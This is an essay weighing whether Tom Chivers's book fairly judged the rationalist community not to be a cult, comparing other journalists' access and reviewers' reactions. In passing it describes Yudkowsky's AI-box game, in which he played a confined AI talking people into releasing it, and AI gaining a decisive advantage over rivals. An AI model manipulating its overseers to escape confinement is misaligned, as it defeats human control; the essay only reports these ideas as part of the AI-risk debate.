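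You can judge whether the rationalists are a cult without knowing whether they are right about AI, but you do need to know how strongly members believe in AI risk and what they do to each other because of it. If you believe that a handful of people might prevent human extinction and that you are one of them, resigning can feel like leaving everyone to die. That makes it harder to leave, whether or not the belief is true.

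### Whether his sympathy affected the verdict

Chivers notices when the rationalists' critics confuse the two questions. It is harder to tell whether he always separated the questions himself, because he found the rationalists' ideas exciting before he met the rationalists.

One way to test Chivers's judgment is to imagine that the group believed something he thought was silly. Suppose he had visited Californians who expected aliens to land within fifty years. They shared houses, many were polyamorous, they loved arguing with sceptics, and they asked for donations to fund research on how to greet the aliens. Would he still have said they weren't a cult?

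Most of Chivers's reasoning would still apply to a group that wanted to welcome imaginary aliens. Its houses would be no more sinister, its willingness to argue would count just as much in its favour, and it would still be a mistake to assume that weird people are wicked. But most reporters would look much harder at the donations. Giving up a tenth of your salary to prevent a real danger is admirable, but if you gave it up to welcome imaginary aliens, people would wonder who had talked you into it. The same goes for devoting your career to the cause. Because Chivers thought AI risk was plausible, he probably saw this dedication as conscientious, though he might have seen it as a sign of a cult in the alien group.

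If Chivers's sympathy affected his verdict, it probably did so here. The effect may have been small, because his main argument doesn't depend on AI risk being plausible. But a cult can form around a true belief, and people can exploit you by asking for money for a good cause. Someone who thinks the cause is good has to remind himself to check whether either is happening.

His attachment to the rationalists grew after the book came out. In February 2021 The New York Times published an article about Slate Star Codex. UnHerd (2021), a site Chivers wrote for, ran a column that described the rationalists as "nerds and weirdos" and criticized most opinion pieces as written to get cheers and boos. Chivers felt "very sort of protective" of the rationalists and thought the affair had been very harsh on them. By 2022 he was going for drinks with effective altruists and had more friends who were rationalists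 and forecasters.

None of this could have influenced what he wrote in 2019, but it would make it harder for him to change his mind. Greenberg's test for a crony belief is to imagine finding good evidence that you are wrong and ask whether you would be embarrassed to tell your friends. Chivers's belief that the rationalists aren't a cult would probably fail that test by now. To his credit, he told Greenberg he hoped it was true that rationalists reward people for reasoning well instead of for reaching the approved answer, but that this might be a crony belief of his own.

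### Feminism and neoreaction

The last two chapters of "Dark Sides" are about whether the rationalists have bad politics, which is a separate question from whether they are a cult.

The feminism chapter is mostly about a comment that Aaronson left on his own blog in late 2014. He wrote that as a teenager and young man he had been terrified that women would find out he was attracted to them and think he was a predator. This fear had made him desperately unhappy. He didn't recognise himself in what feminist writers said about the "male privilege" of nerds, so he described himself as only 97% on board with feminism. Chivers found the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet". Some feminist bloggers found it self-pitying, and one mocked him for wanting women to mop his brow and bring him beer.

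Alexander replied with a furious defence of about 10,000 words. He argued that privilege isn't a single scale, so society can make women in science miserable and also make shy male nerds miserable in other ways. Chivers explains this argument sympathetically. He then discusses Alexander's view that there are few female programmers partly because men and women tend to have different interests, and what he sees as an overreaction to James Damore, an engineer Google sacked in 2017 over a memo that made a similar argument.

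Chivers makes a good case that some people were cruel to Aaronson. But Aaronson is a professor in Texas, and we learn very little from his comment about how rationalist men in Berkeley treat the women they live and work with. Their treatment of women would be more useful to know about in a community that Aaronson says skews male, and it bears more directly on the accusation of a sex cult than the number of partners people have.

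The neoreaction chapter covers Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of a writer who wants to replace democracy and who used to post on Overcoming Bias. It also covers Michael Anissimov and a neoreactionary blog called More Right. Chivers thinks such people were drawn to the community because rationalists will debate almost anyone politely. Misogynists and white nationalists whom other sites would have banned found people willing to hear them out, so more of them came, and outsiders began to associate the rationalists with them. Aaronson thinks this is hard to fix because judging ideas on their merits and being charitable to opponents is more or less the whole point of the community.

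This may have been a serious mistake, but it came from the rationalists' willingness to listen to anybody. That is close to the opposite of how a cult works, since a cult leader tries to control what his followers hear.

### "I'm scared for my children"

Chivers began as a sceptic about AI risk. His introduction takes its title from Crowley's remark that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age. Nearly 260 pages later, in his session with Anna Salamon, Chivers works out how he feels about the remark.

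The exercise builds on a way of handling disagreements between two people. Suppose you favour school uniforms and a friend opposes them. You may find that you like uniforms only because you think they reduce bullying. If your friend can show you that they don't, you will change your mind, so bullying is the crux, and you can stop arguing about everything else. In an internal double crux, both sides of the argument are in your own head. You argue each side in turn until you find the point on which the disagreement depends.

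Chivers warns readers that it all "sounds a bit mystical and self-helpy" but insists that it isn't. Speaking for his sceptical side, he said that he could imagine his children living with climate change. Coastlines would be different and countries he doesn't visit would have famines, but his daughter might be a doctor and his son a journalist, and their lives would be recognisable. He couldn't picture the futures that might follow if the rationalists were right about AI, in which his children die so that a machine can make paperclips, or live on as uploaded minds or pets.

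Chivers realised that fear for his children was behind the "instinctive 'yuck'" he felt when he thought about AI risk. He said that parents should be able to advise their children, and that he couldn't advise his about a future like that. After Salamon told him to pause, he boiled it down to "I'm scared for my children," then apologised because he was crying. "I cry at about half the workshops I do," she said kindly.

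The scene is touching, and Hachette quotes a reviewer who called it "a resonant moment". Chivers learned that some of his scepticism had come from not wanting the conclusion to be true, which is a bad reason for doubting anything, but he learned nothing new about AI. He should therefore have trusted his scepticism less, but this alone shouldn't have made him think AI was more dangerous, because being frightening doesn't make an idea more likely to be true.

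Chivers was there as a reporter, could have stopped the exercise at any time, and went home afterwards and published what happened. His account contains no sign that Salamon told him what to conclude. A suspicious reader could still say that a leader of the group got a visitor alone, walked him through his fears for his children and had him in tears about the end of the world. The exercise might be less harmless for someone whose job depended on the person leading it, since it quickly reveals what frightens people.

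### How likely he thought it was

Chivers based his estimate of the risk on surveys of AI researchers. Church Times reported from the book that about a fifth of them think human-level AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. According to Gavin's more detailed account, 80% of researchers thought it 90% likely that such an AI would exist within a century, and 17% thought the result would be extremely bad. Chivers ended up with a 14% chance of catastrophe, presumably by multiplying 80% by 17%, which gives 13.6%.

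If Gavin has described the surveys correctly, this is a rough way to do it, because the share of researchers who expect a disaster isn't the same as the chance of one. If the worried 17% put the chance of disaster at 60% and everyone else put it at zero, the average would be about 10%. If the worried ones put it at 95% and everyone else at 5%, the average would be about 20%. So the surveys could support a range of answers, and Gavin mentions "very large error bars". He also thought Chivers was too modest and should have weighed the arguments himself instead of deferring to experts.

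One argument in the book for worrying about AI is that we might get no warning. Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they built an aeroplane that flew. But McCluskey noticed that Chivers gives only "vague hints" about why other AIs couldn't stop a bad one. Many leading rationalists think the first AI to cross some threshold would gain a decisive advantage over all its rivals. If they are wrong, a single badly designed AI is much less likely to kill everyone.

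In the passage that Marginal Revolution reprinted, the "small but non-negligible probability" is the chance that the rationalists will turn out to have saved the world, so it isn't comparable to the 14% figure. For that to happen, the danger has to be real, people have to avert it, and the rationalists have to deserve the credit. Chivers could think a catastrophe fairly likely and still doubt that Yudkowsky would be the one to prevent it. In the same passage, he says that AI isn't certain to destroy humanity, but that the possibility is too likely to ignore.

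His view has changed little in later interviews. In early 2021 he called the danger plausible and illustrated it with YouTube, where a system designed to hold people's attention had ended up recommending conspiracy theories, which nobody at the company wanted. But he wondered whether giving money to AI safety was like falling for Pascal's mugging. In this puzzle, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with a fortune inside. However little you trust him, he can always name a sum large enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

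A reader objected that Pascal's mugging is about absurdly small probabilities, below about one in a trillion. The reader was right, and the puzzle didn't apply to Chivers if he still believed anything close to 14%. His other reason for giving to malaria charities was better. He doubted that his own money would make much difference to large research institutes.

By 2022 Chivers was telling Greenberg that human-level AI would probably arrive in his lifetime or his children's. He said it might turn out to be harmless for some unforeseen reason, or clever people might fix the problem, but somebody ought to be working on it. He admired the rationalists for following the argument to a conclusion that most people would avoid because it sounds like science fiction.

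Chivers wrote in 2019 that "sensible, grown-up people" had started to take the danger from AI seriously, and a few years later this was much harder to dispute. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This supports the rationalists' view of AI risk, but it has no bearing on whether they are a cult.

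## What other reporters with access concluded

Chivers is only one reporter, and he liked the people he was judging. His verdict would be much stronger if other reporters had visited the rationalists to find out whether they were a cult and reached the same conclusion. James Barrat (*Our Final Invention*, 2013), Nate Silver (*On the Edge*, 2024) and Tom Ough (*The Anti-Catastrophe League*, 2025) all interviewed people who worry about AI risk, and all three take the danger seriously, but none of them seems to have investigated the cult accusation.

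### Barrat and the president of MIRI

Barrat is a documentary filmmaker who has worked for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS. He wrote *Our Final Invention* to warn people about AI, not to describe the rationalists. Science News describes his interviewees as scientists and engineers developing AI, though the book also gives MIRI a lot of space.

Barrat discovered MIRI through a friend's garbled story about a lone genius who played an AI locked in a box and bet millionaires that he could talk them into letting him out. Barrat traced the story to MIRI's website and emailed Yudkowsky, the man it described. The bets turned out to be for thousands of dollars at most, and Yudkowsky had won three games out of five. To his credit, Barrat printed this less exciting version.

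Barrat then invited himself to the San Francisco flat of Michael Vassar, who was MIRI's president. *Looking into the Future*, an excerpt from the book in the newspaper Greater Kashmir, covers the visit. Barrat says he was "pleased and amazed" that young, intelligent people were devoting their lives to the problem. He also had a reason not to annoy Vassar, because he hoped Vassar would help him reach Yudkowsky, who was secretive about where he lived.

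Barrat raises the cult question in passing. He mentions that MIRI invited sceptics to its yearly conference, including people who thought MIRI was an "apocalyptic techno cult". Vassar smiled at the idea and said that people who come to work for MIRI are "the opposite of joiners", and that they usually see the danger before they know MIRI exists. Barrat doesn't challenge this, and goes on to the story of the box.

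Vassar's answer is better than it looks. If MIRI's staff were already worried about AI when they arrived, MIRI can't have talked them into it. That would make MIRI unlike the cult people tend to imagine, which finds someone lonely and supplies both friends and beliefs.

But Vassar's own history doesn't fit his answer very well. A few paragraphs later, Barrat writes that Vassar had read Yudkowsky's work for years and was thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology. In 2003 he met Yudkowsky and learned about MIRI and the more urgent threat of AI. So he seems to have discovered MIRI and become worried about AI through the same man at about the same time. One exception doesn't refute a claim about what usually happens, but it was an obvious thing to ask him about. And even if every employee had been worried before joining, that would only explain how people join, and someone who joined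 for excellent reasons can still find it very hard to leave.

Barrat reports an accusation against MIRI and a denial from its head. Including the denial is fair to MIRI, but the denial is little evidence that the accusation is false.

The people Barrat wrote about in *Our Final Invention* (2013) were pleased with it. Vassar compared it to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's warning about pesticides, in an endorsement on the website of Abbey's, an Australian bookshop. In another endorsement there, Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, called it the best book yet on "the most important problem of the twenty-first century". Seth Baum, who reviewed the book for Scientific American, disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He still complained that Barrat had spent only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger.

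The most critical of these reviewers, Peter McCluskey (2014), was also an insider. He wrote in a blog post titled *Our Final Invention* that Barrat had presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organised but less rigorous way than Yudkowsky does. He thought Barrat wasn't curious enough about why many AI experts disagreed. Barrat claimed that an AI might become superintelligent within hours, but gave no new reasons to the many researchers who think this too unlikely to bother with. Barrat also insisted that Google must have a secret project to build human-level AI, on the evidence that Google would like to have one, although Google's Peter Norvig had denied it.

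McCluskey was complaining about the book's treatment of AI. But if Barrat didn't ask why experts reject its main argument, he probably didn't look for unhappy former MIRI employees either.

### Silver among the gamblers

Silver is best known for forecasting American elections, and he used to play poker for a living. *On the Edge* is about people who think in probabilities and take big risks. Silver calls their world "the River", which, as The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating* points out, stretches from the casino mogul Steve Wynn to Yudkowsky. Its opponents are "the Village", his name for the progressive establishment in universities, politics and the media. Silver counts himself as part of the River, so although he isn't a rationalist, he is on the rationalists' side in the quarrel his book describes.

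Silver's access to the leading figures was at least as good as Chivers's. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Silver also interviewed but didn't quote, Silver's sources on AI included Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, Silver described Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, as "really cool and really fun" and said that everyone there knew one another. He thought it was more of a rationalist event than an effective altruist one.

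It is harder to say how much time Silver spent with rationalists. On Goodreads, the publisher describes him as "embedding within these worlds", but those worlds also include hedge funds and art collecting. McCluskey, who reviewed this book too, mentions "merely a year's worth of research", which also had to cover poker and venture capital. *Quick Notes on Nate Silver's On the Edge*, published in the newsletter Adjacent Press, estimates that a third of the book is about poker, a third about crypto and a third about EA and the rationalists. If that is roughly right, Silver spent about 150 of the book's 500-plus pages on the two movements, which left plenty of room to address the cult question.

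Silver doesn't seem to have used it for that. McCluskey calls the people in the book "my tribe" and goes through Silver's opinions on AI, charity and utilitarianism in some detail, but never mentions a discussion of whether the tribe is a cult. In his interviews, Silver comes closest to the subject in a remark to Fortune China (2024) about a "bizarre cult of personality" around Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who gave a lot of money to effective altruist causes and went to prison for fraud. That remark was about Bankman-Fried and his admirers, not people in Berkeley group houses.

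Silver spoke to Bankman-Fried five or six times, before, during and after the bankruptcy. He also interviewed Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, and was one of many people who quit it early on. She thought Bankman-Fried was a liability. Chivers's reporting seems to lack sources like her, former colleagues with a grievance. Silver looked for one because he wanted to understand a fraud, but he had no similar reason to find people who had left MIRI or moved out of a group house.

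Silver did find a weakness in the community that is relevant to the verdict. He quotes Habryka's description of effective altruism in 2022 as "the world's biggest trust bubble". Alexander and others have asked who could have known that Bankman-Fried was a fraud on that scale, but Silver told 80,000 Hours that there had been plenty of signs, and that people who assess risks for a living should have assessed those inside their own movement.

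Too much trust can have some of the same results as coercion, even though it is almost the opposite, since nobody has to frighten you into believing your friends. If people assume that anyone who shares their ideals is honest, a person who mistreats an employee or a housemate could get away with it for a long time, as Bankman-Fried got away with misusing his customers' money. Someone might also find it easy to start a cult in such a community, though the community itself wouldn't be one.

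Reviewers noticed how close Silver was to his subjects. *Meet the next New World Order*, a syndicated newspaper review carried by AOL, described the book as about his "famous friends and acquaintances" and their shared beliefs. A critic in The Point called the inhabitants of the River the book's "motley heroes". Even Mowshowitz, who belongs to the River and loved the chapters on gambling, thought Silver was too quick to believe insiders' stories about venture capital and had essentially accepted Altman's version of OpenAI's history. McCluskey, however, thought the book was at least 95% correct.

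These judgments are compatible, because Silver could get nearly all his facts right and still rely too much on what important people told him about themselves. He was also willing to disagree with them. He refuses to call himself an effective altruist, and he thinks Yudkowsky is too attached to one big theory about AI. A review for the Cato Institute called his conclusions sensible and generally middle-of-the-road. Silver did not investigate the cult accusation, but his opinion would have been worth having if he had.

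### Ough and the end of the world

Tom Ough's book is the least useful of the three for this purpose. Ough, a British journalist, profiles people trying to prevent catastrophes of every kind. Three of his fourteen chapters are mainly about AI, and one is a history of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Nick Bostrom worked. The others cover subjects such as asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear weapons and how to feed people if ash blocks out the sun.

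Ough interviewed Bostrom and several AI safety researchers, including Buck Shlegeris, whom Chivers had also met, so he did have contact with AI-risk organisations. But the interviews were about research, and he doesn't mention meetups, group houses or the cult accusation in his summary of the book. He was asking what people are doing about the dangers, which he could answer without looking into the researchers' social lives.

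He is also less of an outsider than Chivers was. According to the publisher's description, which the Times Bookshop reproduces, the book draws on his "experience of working in the field" of existential risk. HarperReach quotes The Times calling *The Anti-Catastrophe League* "consummate and thorough". That may well be true, but the book is about a different subject. It barely counts as an insider-access book, and it provides no evidence about the verdict.

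### What their silence is worth

| Author | Access | Share of the book | The cult question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat (2013) | Visited MIRI's president at home, emailed Yudkowsky, interviewed many AI researchers | MIRI features heavily, among many others | Mentions it and prints MIRI's denial | None of his own |
| Chivers (2019) | Meetups in London and Berkeley, interviews, a CFAR exercise | Most of it | Gives it a chapter | Not a cult |
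| Silver (2024) | Interviews with leading rationalists and effective altruists | About a third, by one reader's estimate | Apparently doesn't investigate it | None known |
| Ough (2025) | Interviews with AI-risk researchers, some work in the field | Four chapters of fourteen on AI and Bostrom's institute | Apparently doesn't raise it | None known |

Of the four reporters, only Chivers considered the accusation at length and rejected it. The other three's silence on it does not count in the rationalists' favour.

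Still, neither Barrat nor Silver reports signs of a cult that controls everyone in the community, which is decent evidence against one. If a leader had to approve every conversation and members were visibly afraid of him, the two reporters would probably have noticed, and they would have had good reason to write about it. Silver was especially likely to be alert, because he had just watched a man he had interviewed go to prison.

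It is very weak evidence against anything smaller or more private, because a reporter who came to ask Yudkowsky about probabilities would most likely not have heard about such things.

The Asterisk article on rationalist cults comes closest to repeating Chivers's investigation. It was written by a rationalist, whose interviewees included exes, former clients and "the dad of my kid's best friend". No outside reporter could get such access, and few editors would normally allow it. The article describes the community as a whole as "remarkably functional", which agrees with Chivers, but it also describes groups within it that went badly wrong. It is an article rather than an insider-access book, and a member has an obvious reason to think well of the community. But the writer investigated the same question as Chivers and was willing to publish an embarrassing answer, and neither Barrat nor Silver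 seems to have got that far.

### The same few people

Even if all four reporters had reached the same verdict, their conclusions wouldn't have been independent, because they shared sources. Yudkowsky corresponded with Barrat and Chivers and talked to Silver. Alexander talked to Chivers and Silver, and Shlegeris talked to Chivers and Ough. Manifold and Manifund's *Manifest 2025* (2025) later listed Robin Hanson, whom Chivers quotes, as a guest alongside Silver and Alexander.

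Some of this is unavoidable. Silver told 80,000 Hours that profiling ten or twelve people would let you trace most of the intellectual history of the two movements. Reporters who want to know where the argument about AI came from have to talk to Yudkowsky, and the several who did can't be faulted for it.

The ten or twelve people who can explain the ideas are the wrong people to ask about coercion, because they are famous within the community and most of them could leave tomorrow and find another job or audience. However honest Yudkowsky is, a reporter who interviews him a fourth time won't learn much about a junior employee who doesn't have those options.

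The books also differ less in outlook than you might expect. Silver came from gambling and Barrat from television, which makes a shared mistake somewhat less likely. But each was impressed by the community's ideas before he finished his book, and each needed its leading figures to talk to him. Chivers and Ough have even more in common, since both worked for the Telegraph and have written for UnHerd, though this doesn't mean either influenced the other.

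### Cade Metz's different approach

In 2025, Cade Metz, the New York Times reporter who wrote the 2021 article about Slate Star Codex, was working on a book about the rationalists. Zack Davis (2025), a longtime member of the community, published some of their correspondence and a transcript of a meeting that October. As Davis understood it, Metz wanted to show how a little-known internet ideology had influenced the founders of the big AI companies.

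Metz's favourite comparison was with religion, which Davis thought explained very little. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been promising immortality and superintelligent machines for years, and his books sound much more like a religion than Yudkowsky's essays do. Davis asked why, if religious appeal were the explanation, the community had formed around Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil. His answer was that Yudkowsky offered a philosophy of reasoning that scientifically minded people found credible.

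This objection is good but not conclusive. Kurzweil was mostly optimistic, and people who expect a disaster have more reason to band together than people who expect things to go well. The argument is also about why people believe in AI risk, and we can't tell from that whether anyone is trapping or punishing them.

Metz had one advantage over the sympathetic reporters in that the people on his email thread were unhappy with the community in various ways. Jessica Taylor had left MIRI and written in 2019 that people had an incentive to invent reasons for expecting powerful AI soon, because it made their projects look important. When Metz asked at the October meeting why the community had stopped thinking, one of the others said, "They got respectable and it turned out thinking wasn't respectable."

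The speaker was Michael Vassar, who had told Barrat more than a decade earlier that people at MIRI were the opposite of joiners. While at MetaMed, Vassar had also cornered a magazine writer at a conference and given him a theory of everything. He is entitled to change his mind about the community, and his criticisms may be correct. But it is a little worrying that a sympathetic author and a sceptical one, writing twelve years apart, both asked the same man.

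## How reviewers judged Chivers's sympathy

In his October 2019 review, Aaronson mentioned that some rationalists liked Chivers's book enough to give copies to their relatives, to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives. One of the people who run LessWrong recommended it to their parents, and Dan Elton, the meetup regular who reviewed it on Goodreads, was considering it as a present. This is a good sign that Chivers described the rationalists accurately, but it is less reassuring about whether he went easy on them, since few people would give a relative a book that made their friends look dangerous.

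### Reviews by members and friends

Aaronson, who appears in the book, called it "a triumph". Chivers had defended Aaronson's comment about his miserable youth, and Aaronson quoted that passage at length in his review. He then gave four reasons why he had moved closer to the rationalists: machine learning had made astounding progress, people worried about AI risk had started publishing research that interested him, Scott Alexander wrote well, and the row over his own comment had, he said, shown him who his friends were.

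A commenter on Aaronson's blog replied that liking someone's essays and having a bad experience with outsiders are good reasons to join a social club, but not an intellectual movement. After all, Aaronson still didn't know whether AI would threaten civilisation in the next 500 years. The commenter had a point. Aaronson may be right about the book, but it took his side in a painful quarrel, so a newspaper editor wouldn't normally have asked him to review it.

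McCluskey was pickier, and found it a bit misleading that Chivers called Yudkowsky and the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians". He said most leading rationalists are consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their results, but mostly avoid committing to anything as specific as utilitarianism and think we should stay uncertain about which moral theory is right.

McCluskey also thought Chivers had missed the point of CFAR. Chivers spends seven chapters on cognitive biases and ends them with a warning that knowing about biases can make you more biased. McCluskey wanted to know what to do about that. Many rationalists see CFAR's training as part of the answer, but when Chivers describes a CFAR exercise much later in the book, he doesn't seem to connect it with biases.

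McCluskey ended his review by saying it would be nice if Chivers and Yudkowsky wrote a book together, and that this one was "a close substitute for such a collaboration". He meant this as a compliment, but a hostile reviewer could have used the same words as a criticism.

David Wood, a futurist who usually quotes Yudkowsky in his talks about AI, called the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical" in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019). He already knew about half of what was in it, and it didn't change his mind about anything, but it made him want to find out more about CFAR's courses.

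Wood treats the word "cult" as the extreme form of a bad habit of calling people who worry about AI egotistical or unqualified instead of answering their arguments. Some critics certainly do this. But someone who had a horrible time in a group house might also say "cult" without trying to avoid an argument about AI.

The LessWrong team member thought Chivers had discussed the cult question sensibly and reached the right answer. The same reader noticed that his short chapters on feminism and neoreaction give more or less the defence Alexander would. An insider who approves of those chapters thinks they sound like Alexander, so Chivers probably relied on one side's account there. The team member's corrections were small. Chivers kept writing "UCLA Berkeley", which combines two universities, and he repeated an interviewee's phrase that blamed LessWrong for some unkind comments on Slate Star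 Codex.

Gavin, another of the book's admirers on Goodreads, expected the worst from a journalist and was relieved that Chivers never comments on anybody's appearance, although his review also quotes Chivers on Buck Shlegeris's "excitingly coloured hair". When Chivers answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, a LessWrong notice, *Tom Chivers, author of “The AI Does Not Hate You”*, said that community members had generally received his book well.

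### What their approval is worth

These reviewers are excellent judges of whether Chivers got the ideas right. McCluskey has had some connection with the rationalists since before they were distinct from transhumanism, an older movement that wants to improve humans with technology. He noticed a mix-up between consequentialist and utilitarian, and someone else noticed a wrong university. If Chivers had garbled the argument about AI, readers like these would have said so at length. They found only minor mistakes, so we can be fairly confident that he explained the rationalists' beliefs well.

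Their approval also supports Chivers's description of what it is like to talk to the rationalists. Julia Wise, who had expected to learn little from the book, wrote on Goodreads that he captured the sense of things in the community "surprisingly well".

But their approval can't show that nobody came to harm. Suppose the head boy of a boarding school and his friends all praised a journalist's book about the school. They would know whether it described the lessons and the jokes correctly. But even if they were honest, they would be the wrong people to ask about bullying, because the bullies might have left them alone. A pupil who had left in misery after a term probably wouldn't review the book.

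Most of the insiders who reviewed Chivers had been happy enough in the community to stay. Elton thought he handled the cult question particularly well, but wished he had spent more time with people in person, perhaps by going to parties. As far as Elton could tell, Chivers had met a few people in the Bay Area and gone to a LessWrong meetup in Britain. Elton probably undercounted the meetups, but even as a member who agreed with the verdict, he found the reporting behind it a little thin.

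### Outside reviewers

Reviewers with no stake in the community were less interested in whether it was a cult. In his Spectator review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, Poole (2019) called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled". He asked whether the rationalists were another movement expecting the end of the world, or perhaps a sex cult, and answered that we might need to take them seriously even if they were. He compared AI to a large asteroid, which is unlikely to hit us but could wipe us out if it did. That is a good reason to separate the question of whether the community is a cult from the question of whether AI is dangerous, because the way people live doesn't affect whether the danger they warn about is real.

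Poole never mentions that Chivers considered the cult accusation and rejected it. He introduces the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose book on AI he was reviewing alongside Chivers's, as "not among the cultists". This was presumably a joke, but it suggests that Chivers had not convinced him that the word is misleading. Most of the full review, which The Spectator Australia also ran, is about Russell's book, which Poole found better reasoned and more orderly.

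*Saving the world from AI?*, Balakrishnan's review in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, recommended Chivers's book to anyone who lies awake worrying about robots. Balakrishnan was surprised to learn how many well-funded institutions work on the problem. He described the rationalists as a Silicon Valley group, led by Yudkowsky, trying to save mankind from the wrong kind of AI. That description would also fit many cults, so a reader could finish Chivers's book and still see the rationalists as followers of one man.

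The Times seems to have liked the book very much. Hachette quotes it as calling the book "an intellectual history of our times", and Janklow & Nesbit's *Tom Chivers in Sunday Times Best Books of the Year* says the Sunday Times included it in its selection for 2019. Hachette also quotes the TLS, which found the book informative and moving, and said that Chivers was following a formula that chroniclers of Silicon Valley had developed for Wired in the 1990s. Publishers and agents don't advertise complaints, so these extracts show that some critics enjoyed the book, but not whether they doubted its verdict.

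In a leader, Church Times used the book to worry about satnavs, the arms industry and the lack of an ethical framework for AI. It didn't raise the cult question, on which a church newspaper might have had something interesting to say.

Ordinary readers mostly liked the book. Of the 429 people who had rated it on Goodreads, 68% gave it four or five stars and about 8% gave it one or two. But some readers didn't fully accept Chivers's favorable verdict on the rationalists. One complained of learning about Silicon Valley "pseudo tech cults" and hardly anything about AI. Meagan Houle came away admiring the rationalists but still wrote that they "may or may not be in a cult".

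A reader called Ostap gave the book four stars and came away thinking the rationalists were less clever than he had believed. This is quite good evidence that Chivers didn't whitewash them, since a propagandist would have left out whatever disappointed Ostap.

### The nearest thing to a hostile review

No newspaper or magazine seems to have published a substantive hostile review. The harshest serious review is by Tom H., a Goodreads reader who was researching an article about Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser. He called the book "deeply uncritical" and "half science reporting, half fan letter". He considered giving it one star but gave it two, because he thought one would reflect his dislike of the rationalists more than the quality of the book.

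Tom H.'s best point was that Chivers usually seemed to learn about a criticism of the AI argument from the same people who had made the argument, and so always had their answer ready. If you hear every objection together with its rebuttal, they will all look weak. Gavin, who loved the book, thought there were much better critics than the ones Chivers interviewed, including the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, who argued that aligning an AI amounts to solving ethics and decision theory at once. But Gavin admitted that anonymous bloggers aren't ideal subjects for a popular book.

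Tom H. also wanted Chivers to ask why the conclusions that rationalists reach by reasoning so often match what they already preferred, and whether ignoring politeness when stating facts is really a virtue. These are good questions. He thought Chivers wasted time on the red herring of whether polyamory makes the rationalists a sex cult. So even Tom H., the most hostile reviewer, accused Chivers of being soft on the rationalists' ideas and manners, not of overlooking mistreatment. He preferred Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which he thought was just as biased in the other direction but had an argument of its own.

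Milder critics said similar things. Matt, who disagrees with almost everything the rationalists believe, called Chivers "a generous and sincere outsider" but found him too eager to go along with some of their oddities. He decided this might be for the best, since harsher accounts of the rationalists are easy to find.

A self-described rationalist sympathiser was more troubled. This reader had enjoyed the book in February 2021 as a relief from the press coverage of Alexander, but then wondered whether it was enjoyable only because Chivers was nice to people who deserved more niceness, and suspected that he had written it for the same reason. In this reader's view, Chivers had shown that bad criticisms of the rationalists were bad, but had not explained what MIRI had produced or what other scientists thought of it.

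The lack of a proper attack on the book doesn't mean everyone agreed with Chivers. By his own account the book probably sold poorly, and editors have little reason to pay someone to attack a book few people are reading. The rationalists' fiercest critics mostly attack the community and don't discuss Chivers. A former member with a grievance might not have heard of the book, or might not have wanted to discuss it in public.

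### Was he a closet rationalist?

Aaronson had expected a different criticism, that Chivers understood the rationalists so well, and agreed with them so often, that he must secretly be one. He replied in advance that the book is what you get if you treat the rationalists as very clever people who might have something to teach you, "rather than as monkeys in a zoo". He also pointed out how often Chivers had challenged them.

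This is a good defence of how Chivers handled the ideas. You can't judge whether an argument is sound if you've decided beforehand to find it funny. But it doesn't defend how he handled the cult question, because a reporter can take people's ideas seriously and still ask to speak to their former housemates.

The word "closet" is unfair in any case, because Chivers has never hidden his sympathy. In a passage of the book that Marginal Revolution reprinted, he says he thinks it is good that the rationalists made people take AI risk seriously. On the forum in 2021, he described himself as someone "who really likes MIRI", in an answer advising effective altruists not to recommend it to beginners. He didn't count himself as a member of the community, and said he gave too little to charity to deserve to call himself an effective altruist, but promised to double his monthly donation.

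One Goodreads reviewer, Kerkko Pelttari, thought Chivers was in a strong position to defend the weirder parts of the community because he was a sympathiser but not a member. Pelttari was right, and Chivers's sympathy matters for the same reason. Readers automatically discount what members say about their own group and are more likely to believe an outsider, so an outsider who is a little too generous can mislead them more than a member would.

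But closeness alone doesn't explain what Chivers missed. The Asterisk writer was much closer to the community than he was and found members unusually honest in interviews, but still described some groups as badly dysfunctional. A sympathetic reporter can learn unpleasant things if the people who know about them are willing to talk.

### The quarrel with The New York Times

In June 2020, a year after the book came out, Cade Metz of The New York Times contacted Chivers while researching an article about Slate Star Codex. Chivers found him completely reasonable. Metz had read the blog and seemed impressed by it, and Chivers was convinced the article would be broadly positive. He gave Metz an interview, encouraged other people to talk to him if they felt comfortable, and did his best to reassure Alexander.

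Then Metz said that the article would include Alexander's real surname. Alexander was a practising psychiatrist and didn't want his patients to find his blog. Strangers had also been harassing him, and one had tried to get him sacked by ringing his clinic and pretending to be a patient. On 23 June he deleted the blog.

Chivers took Alexander's side in UnHerd that week. He called the loss of the blog a disaster and disclosed that he was "a huge fan" of it. He was fairly restrained about the Times, guessing that it was following its own rules, not trying to hurt anyone. He said people often exaggerate when they claim the internet has made them unsafe. He also admitted that he had once worked out Alexander's surname from clues on the blog, which he called mildly creepy. Aaronson recommended the piece to his readers in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*.

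Chivers was less restrained when the Times article appeared in February 2021. Chivers (2021) declined to say whether it was a hit job, but thought it came "perilously close to outright misrepresentation". Metz had written that Alexander aligned himself with Charles Murray, who had proposed a link between race and IQ. Chivers replied that in the post concerned, Alexander agreed with Murray only that genes play some part in poverty, and didn't mention race. Anyone can check this complaint against the post, so it doesn't depend on Chivers's feelings about Alexander.

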